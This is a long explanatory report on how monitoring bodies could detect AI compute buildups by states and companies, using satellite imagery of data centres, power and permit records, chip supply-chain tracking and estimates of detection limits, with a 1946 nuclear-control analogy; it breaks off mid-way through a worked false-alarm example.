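# Early warning of AI compute buildups: monitoring bodies set up in advance

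## What early warning of an AI buildup means

An AI compute buildup is a large increase in the computing power ("compute") that a state or company controls for artificial intelligence, or a large shift of its existing compute towards developing stronger models. Early warning means noticing a buildup and telling others while they can still respond.

In a hypothetical case, a company spends a year filling a data centre with AI chips. Rival firms and foreign governments assume the site is an ordinary commercial project, and for most of that year they may well be right. The company then devotes the whole site to a single new model, and outsiders learn of the model months later, when the company is already using it. A gain in capability is a decisive jump if it is so large and fast that its holder benefits before rivals or regulators can respond. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*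 (2025) links the fear of such a jump to writers who expect advanced AI to yield new weapons. One of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI progress speeds up sharply. That is a forecast, and nobody has yet seen a decisive jump, but a fair chance of one is enough to justify early warning.

### Compute as a total and as a rate

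*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. Compute comes from physical chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres that draw large amounts of power. A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system. In a training run, a cluster processes huge quantities of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Training takes more compute than any other part of developing a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests.

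Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, and a chip or cluster by its rate in FLOP per second. The abbreviations for the two quantities look alike, and people often confuse them.

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia that serves as a common yardstick. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites Nvidia's figure for the chip's peak rate in a number format common in training: 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or about 10^15. No real run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak that does useful work is the utilisation. At 40% utilisation:

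100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So this cluster finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The same cluster would do that in a little over two hours. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10^25 FLOP, which would take the cluster just under three days.

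The 29-day estimate depends heavily on the 40% figure, which is reasonable for a large H100 cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports 43% on 8,192 of these chips and 38% on 16,384. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% for steady running on a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, and 18% once restarts are included. *Deep Ignorance* reached 56% in a small run on 128 H100s. The example run would take 55 days at 21% and 21 days at 56%. Neither percentage transfers neatly to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but the spread suggests that an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and start date could still misjudge the finish date by a month.

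A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s would complete the same run in about nine and a half months. If a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies, is set on total compute, both runs count the same. But someone watching power lines from outside is much more likely to notice the larger cluster.

Redirecting existing chips is harder still to notice, because no new hardware needs to arrive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the economics of a pause in AI development, starting from the fact that the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. In the model's hypothetical baseline, a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Moving the customers' share into capability research would nearly double the compute for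 that research overnight. Because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, the pace of progress would rise by a little under 40%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also uses invented figures to illustrate a deliberate slowdown, in which capability research takes 20% of compute instead of 66%. From outside the data centre, the two cases could look the same. This is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report the split regularly and auditors to check it.

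### Warning, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI monitoring tend to mix up three tasks. Warning means telling others that something is coming. Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement means stopping a breach or penalizing the offender.

Detecting an AI buildup and responding to it are separate tasks, and an organisation can do one without the other. Wasil and colleagues define verification as detecting non-compliance. They review ten methods, from satellite images to inspections of chip factories, and leave the response to a violation for future work. Sastry and colleagues similarly distinguish visibility from enforcement. An international chip registry gives governments visibility, while a physical limit on how many chips can work together enforces a cap whether or not anyone is monitoring.

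Most detailed plans for monitoring compute assume a cap on development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one such regime, in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers do more with less compute. The regime has to be this extensive because a single successful breach could defeat its purpose.

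An early-warning agreement does not have to cap AI capability. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy and defence, describes such an agreement as weaker than a cap but still useful. In its reference case, the United States and China both continue developing AI, but each declares large training runs in advance. A jointly governed secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy. The declarations still need to be verified, but the secretariat checks only whether each side is being open about its AI development, since neither has promised to limit it.

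A monitoring agreement would let a country that fears falling behind see what the leader is doing. A country that expects its lead to last has less reason to sign, because it would be giving that information away. The analysis simply assumes that both sides dislike surprise enough to accept some monitoring, and much depends on that assumption.

### The danger signals of 1946

The idea that a control system should give early warning goes back to the first months of the nuclear age. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to study the control of atomic energy. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which lists six criteria for a workable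 plan. One is that the plan must provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" when a nation takes steps that may be the beginning of atomic warfare. The signals must also come early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. Wasil and colleagues cite the 1946 report in a footnote and apply the same standard to AI, saying that verification should give "early and reliable warning signs".

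The consultants did not expect inspectors to produce such signals, because peaceful and military atomic work share many of the same steps, and an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its operators intended. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own all uranium mines, refineries and plants that make bomb material, and that nobody else be allowed to run one. Any other uranium mine would then be a danger signal, whatever its owner's stated purpose. The consultants argued that an illegal operation is far easier to discover than the misuse of a lawful one.

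They also counted on the time it would take to turn reactor fuel into weapons. Nations could run certain power reactors themselves, because a government that diverted the fuel might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

The scheme was never put into practice. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of it, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations (Wikipedia, *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*). The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore sets a standard for warning but provides no evidence that anyone can meet it.

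AI compute lacks both of the features the consultants relied on. Building a large data centre is ordinary, lawful business, so seeing one built proves little about its purpose. Chips that answer customers' questions can also be used to train a model without years of reprocessing first. A warning system without a cap is less restrictive, but its evidence is more ambiguous because nearly everything it detects has an innocent explanation. The duty to declare large training runs would reduce some of that ambiguity, since an undeclared run would itself be a warning sign, much like the unlicensed mine.

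How early a warning must come also changes over time. Its usefulness depends on the warning margin, the time left after others have noticed, confirmed, gained access, decided and acted. Gan calculates how long a trailing country that broke a mutual pause would need to catch a leader that had stopped. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months two years in, if both sides kept accumulating chips. These figures rest on assumed inputs, but it is hard to dispute that the catch-up time shrinks as long as compute keeps growing.

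### A body that exists before the alarm

If time is that short, it matters whether the people who must judge an alarm are already at work when it comes. A pre-committed body is a monitoring organisation whose founders settle its mandate, staff, access rights and triggers before any particular alarm. A trigger is a level of an observable sign, or indicator, that obliges the body or its members to take a step agreed in advance. The alternative is an inquiry that governments set up after the alarm, while the buildup continues as they choose its members, agree on its terms and negotiate access to the sites.

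The 1946 consultants were an inquiry of this second sort. They first met on 23 January, months after the bombs had fallen on Japan, and reported 52 days later, on 16 March. They worked on almost nothing else, had unlimited access to the American facilities they needed, and could draw on a technical committee's earlier study of inspection. Even so, they called their report only "a place to begin". If the imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips had started its run when they first met, it would have finished three weeks before they reported. The comparison is a little unfair, since the consultants were designing a world system and a modern inquiry might only have to establish what one company is doing. However, the consultants had the advantage that nobody was hiding anything from them.

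The consultants' plan did include some pre-commitment. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it would present a *prima facie* case to an outside body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. The consultants admitted that this raised many questions. But if states agree on a procedure in advance, they at least avoid arguing about it while the suspect plant is running.

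A drawback of settling triggers early is that they go out of date. Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to shift, and wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would notice. They wrote that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle the searcher has never heard of.

### Hardware and capability

The same difficulty arises in AI, where a buildup can mean more hardware (chips, buildings and power supply) or more capable models. The two usually rise together, since more compute tends to produce a better model, but the amount of compute needed for a given level of capability keeps changing. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut this amount by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In the earlier example, a model that needs 100,000 H100s for 29 days this year would next year need about 33,000 at the low estimate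 and about 1,700 at the high one. A monitor designed to detect the original cluster might detect one of 33,000 chips but would very likely miss one of 1,700. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares ways of enforcing AI agreements, finds that detecting hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail as the threshold has to be lowered.

The ratio of two countries' chips is also a poor guide to the gap between their AI abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months. In January 2025, a strong model from DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, caught markets off guard. Hardware still matters, and 80,000 Hours itself argues that China could not keep pace without American help.

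*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that much policy writing replaces the claim that "compute is a bottleneck for frontier research" with the claim that "compute is a proxy for the risk of weapons". For early warning, the first claim is enough to justify watching large clusters, but sounding an alarm on a chip count alone would require the second, which is much weaker.

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real training run. A hall full of new chips shows that its owner could carry out a large training run, but the owner may only ever use it to serve customers. A monitor that misses a training run has few later chances to detect the model because, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

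Monitoring capability directly would avoid some of these mistakes, but few tools exist for doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the field's gaps. It suggests measures such as the share of a laboratory's code and experiments that AI agents produce, and the number and length of the experiments they run. Laboratories are best placed to collect these figures, so outside monitors would probably need their cooperation, whereas a satellite can photograph a cooling plant without anyone's permission.

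## Buildings, power and chips as signs of a buildup

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs rows of outdoor cooling machines to remove it. An outsider who counts those machines in a satellite photograph can estimate how much power the site uses, and from that roughly how many chips it holds. *Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains how to do this. Epoch AI publishes data on AI, and by the end of November 2026 it had estimates for 99 sites around the world.

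### From a photograph to a chip count

Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. In general they look for cooling units (boxes with fans on top), rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid, because even a warehouse of the same size would not need all three.

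In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough of them to power the whole site, so the generators' total capacity suggests the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name.

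The cooling units provide a separate estimate. An analyst identifies the type of unit, then counts the units and their fans. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model estimates how much heat a unit of that type and size can remove. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model puts their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implies. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

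IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting. IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the servers and network around it. Epoch often does not know which chips a site uses. In those cases, it assumes the site uses the chip models its owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

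Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* applies these steps to an eight-building site in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch already had the site in an older database. A permit application for the first two buildings contained blueprints, and Crusoe, the site's developer, had published power figures. Satellite close-ups showed rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the analysts recognised as air-cooled chillers. From these and other sources, Epoch had six estimates of the total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW, of which about 103 MW is IT power.

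The power needed per chip can come from another site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a stock-market filing in which SpaceX puts about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at roughly 210 MW of server power. Epoch's standard allowance for other computing equipment is 14%. So for one Abilene building:

210 MW × 1.14 ÷ 110,000 chips = 2.2 kilowatts per chip

103 MW ÷ 2.2 kilowatts per chip = about 47,000 chips

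Epoch itself assumes the building holds 50,000 chips. Each of these chips performs like about 2.5 H100s, so Epoch estimates the building's capacity at 127,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match its performance) and the whole site's at 1,019,000. The label "GB200" can mean either a single chip or a module containing two, so an analyst who misreads it will be off by a factor of two.

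Cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, mainly because overhead images don't show how fast the fans are meant to run. For one Abilene building, that gives a range of 64,000 to 254,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates have been more accurate in practice. Its model was nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, and its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other reference values Epoch had. Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which would narrow the range for the Abilene building to between 91,000 and 178,000. However, Epoch tuned the model on the same reference values, so it may well be less accurate at an unfamiliar site. Mistaking the type of cooling causes larger errors. When Epoch treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as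 cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts (GW, or 1,500 MW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Abilene is better documented than most sites. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 MW, an average of exactly 103 MW each. This supports the power figure, though Oracle and Crusoe may have been quoting the same plans. It does not support the chip count.

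A twofold error is tolerable for early warning. If all its chips could work together as efficiently as the cluster in the earlier example, the Abilene site would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The run would take a day and a half with twice the compute and six days with half, and a rival could do little either way once it had begun. The largest single site's compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a twofold error equals about seven months of growth. The error matters more when a rule depends on the number. A site that appears to reach a trigger of one million H100-equivalents might have half a million, or two million.

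### How much notice construction gives

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* breaks construction into stages that an analyst can follow: clearing the site, planning the halls, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, adding the roof and cladding, and installing cooling and power equipment. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of servers will stand. Commissioning, when the operator brings the systems into service, comes last and is mostly invisible from above.

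Early stages are also the cheapest to watch. Free satellite images with ten-metre pixels show cleared land and new buildings, and Epoch AI says low-resolution images arrive about every three days, clouds permitting. Identifying equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and seeing the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Recent images of that quality can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

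Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in November 2025 that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. The time available for a warning is shorter, because chips start work long before a site reaches a gigawatt. Epoch's site histories, including *Colossus 1* and *Huawei Horinger*, give the following dates.

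| Site | First visible work | First large block of chips running | Time between | Compute at that point (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 100,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | under 8 months | 278,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 127,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 19,000 |

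xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 quickly because it put the chips in a former Electrolux building. The first visible sign was a new road. An observer waiting for cleared land or a new roof would have seen neither, so relying on those signs is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch the fastest buildups.

When a company puts up a new building, the finished roof helps predict when the site will start running. Epoch AI assumes by default that this happens 150 days later, after workers have fitted out the interior and installed and connected the servers. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch assumes a later date. The interval varies a good deal. One Abilene building had its roof by late September 2025, and Epoch estimates that it started running about eight months later, in May 2026.

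An observer can also warn of a buildup that never happens. Work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site paused in January 2025, and OpenAI later pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, which Epoch AI cites as an example of plans changing even after construction begins.

### Images against announcements at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company statements for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the project on 15 October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Images from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards but did not show what would be built there. An image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed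 ground and the outline of the site, so Khazna's claim to have broken ground was accurate.

Images did not support Khazna's later claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and images from May and June showed them still laying what looked like concrete slabs. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the opening date also slipped. In the same statement, Khazna said it would complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

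Khazna's announcements made the project look further along than it was. For early warning, overstating progress is less dangerous than understating it, because rivals who believed the announcements would have reacted too early rather than too late. A company hiding a buildup would understate its progress, and the Ajman case doesn't show whether observers would detect that, because Khazna had made the site's location public.

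According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. The aerial photographs came from an aeroplane hired for the purpose. The federation argues that a satellite could have done the same job, which is plausible for objects of that size.

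The report also used images to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had published a picture marking two substations, one of 8 MW and another planned for 150 MW. A later image showed a new substation about as large as the 150 MW one, so the site could probably draw another 150 MW. This was consistent with the utility's figures, which showed that xAI was receiving 150 MW in May 2025 and had asked for 150 MW more. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW.

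In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or their power use from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that images cannot show the chips inside a building, and recommends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It also doubts that analysts could pick out large data centres without knowing where to look. Epoch's Mississippi discovery is consistent with that doubt, because a news report had already narrowed the search to one county. The federation report's author had worked on Epoch's satellite project, so the report's support for Epoch's method is not independent.

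### Signs that a site is running

Ordinary photographs reveal less about a site once construction ends, so Epoch AI relies on small clues at Huawei's Horinger site. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. In March 2026, water vapour above some of the cooling towers suggested that one building was running. The building next to it had no vapour and still had a crane overhead. By May, the second building's fans showed smears and cars were parked in front, and Epoch counted it as operational.

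These clues show that a building is on, but not how heavily its chips are being used. Equipment changes can also mislead observers. When xAI replaced chillers with cooling towers at Colossus 1 in September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's compute from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, then restored the earlier figure in November, when it expected a new substation to be supplying power.

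Thermal images would show heat directly. Epoch's researchers sometimes use thermal pictures from drones to judge whether a site has started up. In March 2026 the satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which takes thermal images as sharp as 3.5 metres per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists expects that such images could reveal warm roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing them on data centres to future research. At that resolution an observer might see which buildings are warm, but not what their chips are doing.

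### Following chips from the factory

Monitors can also track chips well before they reach a data centre. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, fabrication plants make them, and other firms supply memory and assemble boards and server racks. Very few companies carry out some of these steps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, share the market for the fast memory these chips use. A monitor with access to a handful of plants could therefore count most of the world's AI chips as they were made.

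Tracking advanced chips after they are made would require a registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses proposals to give each chip an identifier and record its movements from fabrication through deployment to destruction. It compares this to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check that a country has the uranium and plutonium listed in its records. The comparison works best at the point where chips leave the factory, because much of Nvidia's hardware then reaches its final buyer through server makers and distributors, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership figures notes.

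Without access to such records, outsiders work from financial reports. Epoch estimates total sales from chip companies' revenues and average prices. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that this gave a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. To divide the total among owners, Epoch starts from Nvidia's statements that about half its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, then splits that half using analysts' estimates. It also checks the results against the buyers' reported spending. For example, if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

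Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives informed guesses about who owns the world's AI compute. It attributes over 70% to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total. Ownership in China is harder to determine. Epoch assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, and it does not explicitly model smuggled Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips still count in Nvidia's sales, so they would probably be assigned to the wrong owner or to the "Other" category. Chips that a state made in secret would be missing from the total.

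Epoch AI can place far fewer chips at a known address. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its catalogue of sites covered 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from 44% in September. The catalogue mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and small sites are easy to miss, so the remaining compute is not necessarily hidden.

In principle, a monitor could subtract the chips at a company's known sites from the chips it owns and ask where the rest are. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s is less than 1% of the world total, too small to detect with uncertainty this wide. Epoch also uses its ownership data to guess which chips a site contains, and its site data to work out how many chips xAI owns. Agreement between the two sets of estimates is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

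Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on. Epoch therefore estimates chip use separately from ownership, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers only five developers, all American, and relies partly on what they disclose about their power capacity.

### Early signs and precise signs

| Sign | When it appears | What an observer learns | Whose cooperation it takes |
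|---|---|---|---|
| Reported chip orders | Sometimes before the building is finished | Planned type and number of chips | Someone willing to talk |
| Permits and filings | Before or during construction | Planned power and layout | A local government that publishes them |
| Cleared land, foundations, roofs | Months to years before operation | Location and rough size | Nobody's |
| Cooling units and substations | Weeks to months before operation | Power, within about a factor of two | Nobody's |
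| Moving fans, vapour, heat | Once the site is running | Which buildings are on | Nobody's |
| Sales and ownership estimates | After companies report their results | Rough totals for each large owner | Companies that report to investors |
| Chip registry (a proposal) | From the factory onwards | An exact count and the registered owner | Manufacturers, owners and governments |

The earliest signs tend to be the least certain. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it was still building in Inner Mongolia. The report specified the type of chip and its purpose, which was serving users rather than training, but it relied on anonymous sources, and the schedule depended on how many chips Huawei could make. Epoch AI projects that a new Horinger building will gain about 37,000 H100-equivalents from some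 76,000 chips of the same type. At that rate, 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Abilene's capacity. A raw chip count is therefore a poor measure of a buildup until it is converted to a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

Cooling equipment is probably the best single sign that an observer can see without anyone's permission, but it gives short notice. At Colossus 2, an image from early September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and the first chips were running about six weeks later. At the first Abilene building, the gap was three months. An observer who has followed the site since the land was cleared can use that time to refine an existing estimate, but one who first notices the site when the chillers arrive has very little time left.

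Power is also becoming a weaker guide to compute as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will rise by two thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 MW, while its compute more than quadruples, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Presumably most of the difference comes from newer chips that do more work per watt. A monitor tracking only power would miss most of the growth in compute.

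Better chips also let more compute fit into sites that are hard to find. Epoch AI says it is most likely to miss data centres using less than 100 MW. With chips like those at Abilene, such a site could hold roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

A buildup can happen without construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at close to zero for a developer that rents less than $30 million of chips, about six months for one that buys them in bulk, and one to two years for one that has to build a data centre. Even a very large developer can avoid the wait by renting a finished site. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to take over all the compute at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using them by 1 June. A satellite image from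 15 June shows new solar panels next to the building and no other major change since February. Outsiders knew about the new user because Anthropic had announced it.

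## Finding facilities that nobody has declared

Most of the estimates so far began with a site that somebody had announced, reported on or applied to build. A monitoring body also has to look for undeclared facilities, meaning sites with AI chips that the owner has not reported to it. This is harder because the analyst has to search a whole country without an address to start from.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under the agreement's control. They divide the task into three problems. Preventing escape means ensuring that chips at monitored sites do nothing forbidden. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means ensuring that every new chip goes to a monitored site. Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips outside monitored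 sites.

They argue that as the amount of compute needed for a breach falls, detecting hidden data centres is the first safeguard to fail. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check. At a monitored site, by contrast, inspectors can check each chip, so it makes little difference whether a breach takes 100,000 chips or 100, and as a last resort they can cut the power. New chips depend on very few suppliers (a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits), so governments could count the chips or even halt production. Secret chip factories may become possible if simpler chips are enough, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

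Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, but law, cost or national sovereignty could stop a monitor sooner. They also have in mind agreements that restrict AI development. Under an agreement that only provides early warning, "escape" would mean an undeclared training run instead of a forbidden one, but hidden chips would pose the same problem.

### The ten-megawatt floor

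Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The difference is mainly in the cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have cooling towers, so a row of towers beside one looks odd. A 1 MW facility can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and a 100 kW facility fits inside a 12-metre container.

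| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres above this power worldwide | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 79 years |

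The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed many sites in China. The times scale up from the earlier example, in which 100,000 H100s took about 29 days.

So a site at the limit of detection could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Enforcing some proposed agreements would require detecting much smaller runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap total training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The same site would reach the lowest cap in three days and the highest in almost eight years. The 100 chips in the container, which no satellite would detect, would reach the lowest cap in 289 days.

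The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for recognising data centres. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

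Better chips will also let more compute fit under the floor. At the compute per watt that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the run in about four months.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide a facility. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Sales data give only a loose upper bound on hidden capacity. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its ownership data to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each of those matched an H100 and all were used together, they would finish the run in three days.

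Electricity records could also help find undeclared data centres, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. A monitor would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and the company has no record of power that a site generates for itself.

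### Training across several sites

A developer doesn't have to do a whole training run in one place. Chips that train a model together are normally in the same building because they constantly exchange data over very fast links. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets separate groups of chips work independently and share their results only occasionally. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a refinement that reduces the demands on the connection further, because the groups share one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data is in transit.

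The company Prime Intellect used an open-source version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (weights). The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, so the method is much less certain to suit a frontier training run. If it did, and the slow connections did not reduce efficiency, ten sites of 10,000 H100s each could do the work of the 100,000-chip cluster, and each site would be only just large enough for satellites to detect reliably. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each could do the same work, all well below that size.

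But more sites also give a monitor more chances. Suppose, as an illustration, that a monitor has a 3% chance of finding each of 100 small sites, and that the chances are independent. The probability of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.97^100 = 95%

If each site has a 0.5% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one of 100 sites falls to 39%. Splitting a run therefore makes it harder to detect only if the chance of finding each site drops faster than the number of sites rises. That may well happen below 10 MW, because the cooling equipment stops being distinctive. Finding one site is also less useful when a run is split, because a thousand chips in a rented building could easily belong to a small cloud company, and the building by itself would not lead investigators to the other 99.

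### Ten thousand buildings and two real sites

Clymer's classifier found every large data centre in its sample, but in a wide search the number of ordinary buildings a test flags by mistake matters just as much. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a monitor has 10,000 candidate buildings, two of which are undeclared AI facilities. A test detects 90% of real facilities and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings:

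2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real sites flagged, on average

9,998 × 0.01 = about 100 false leads

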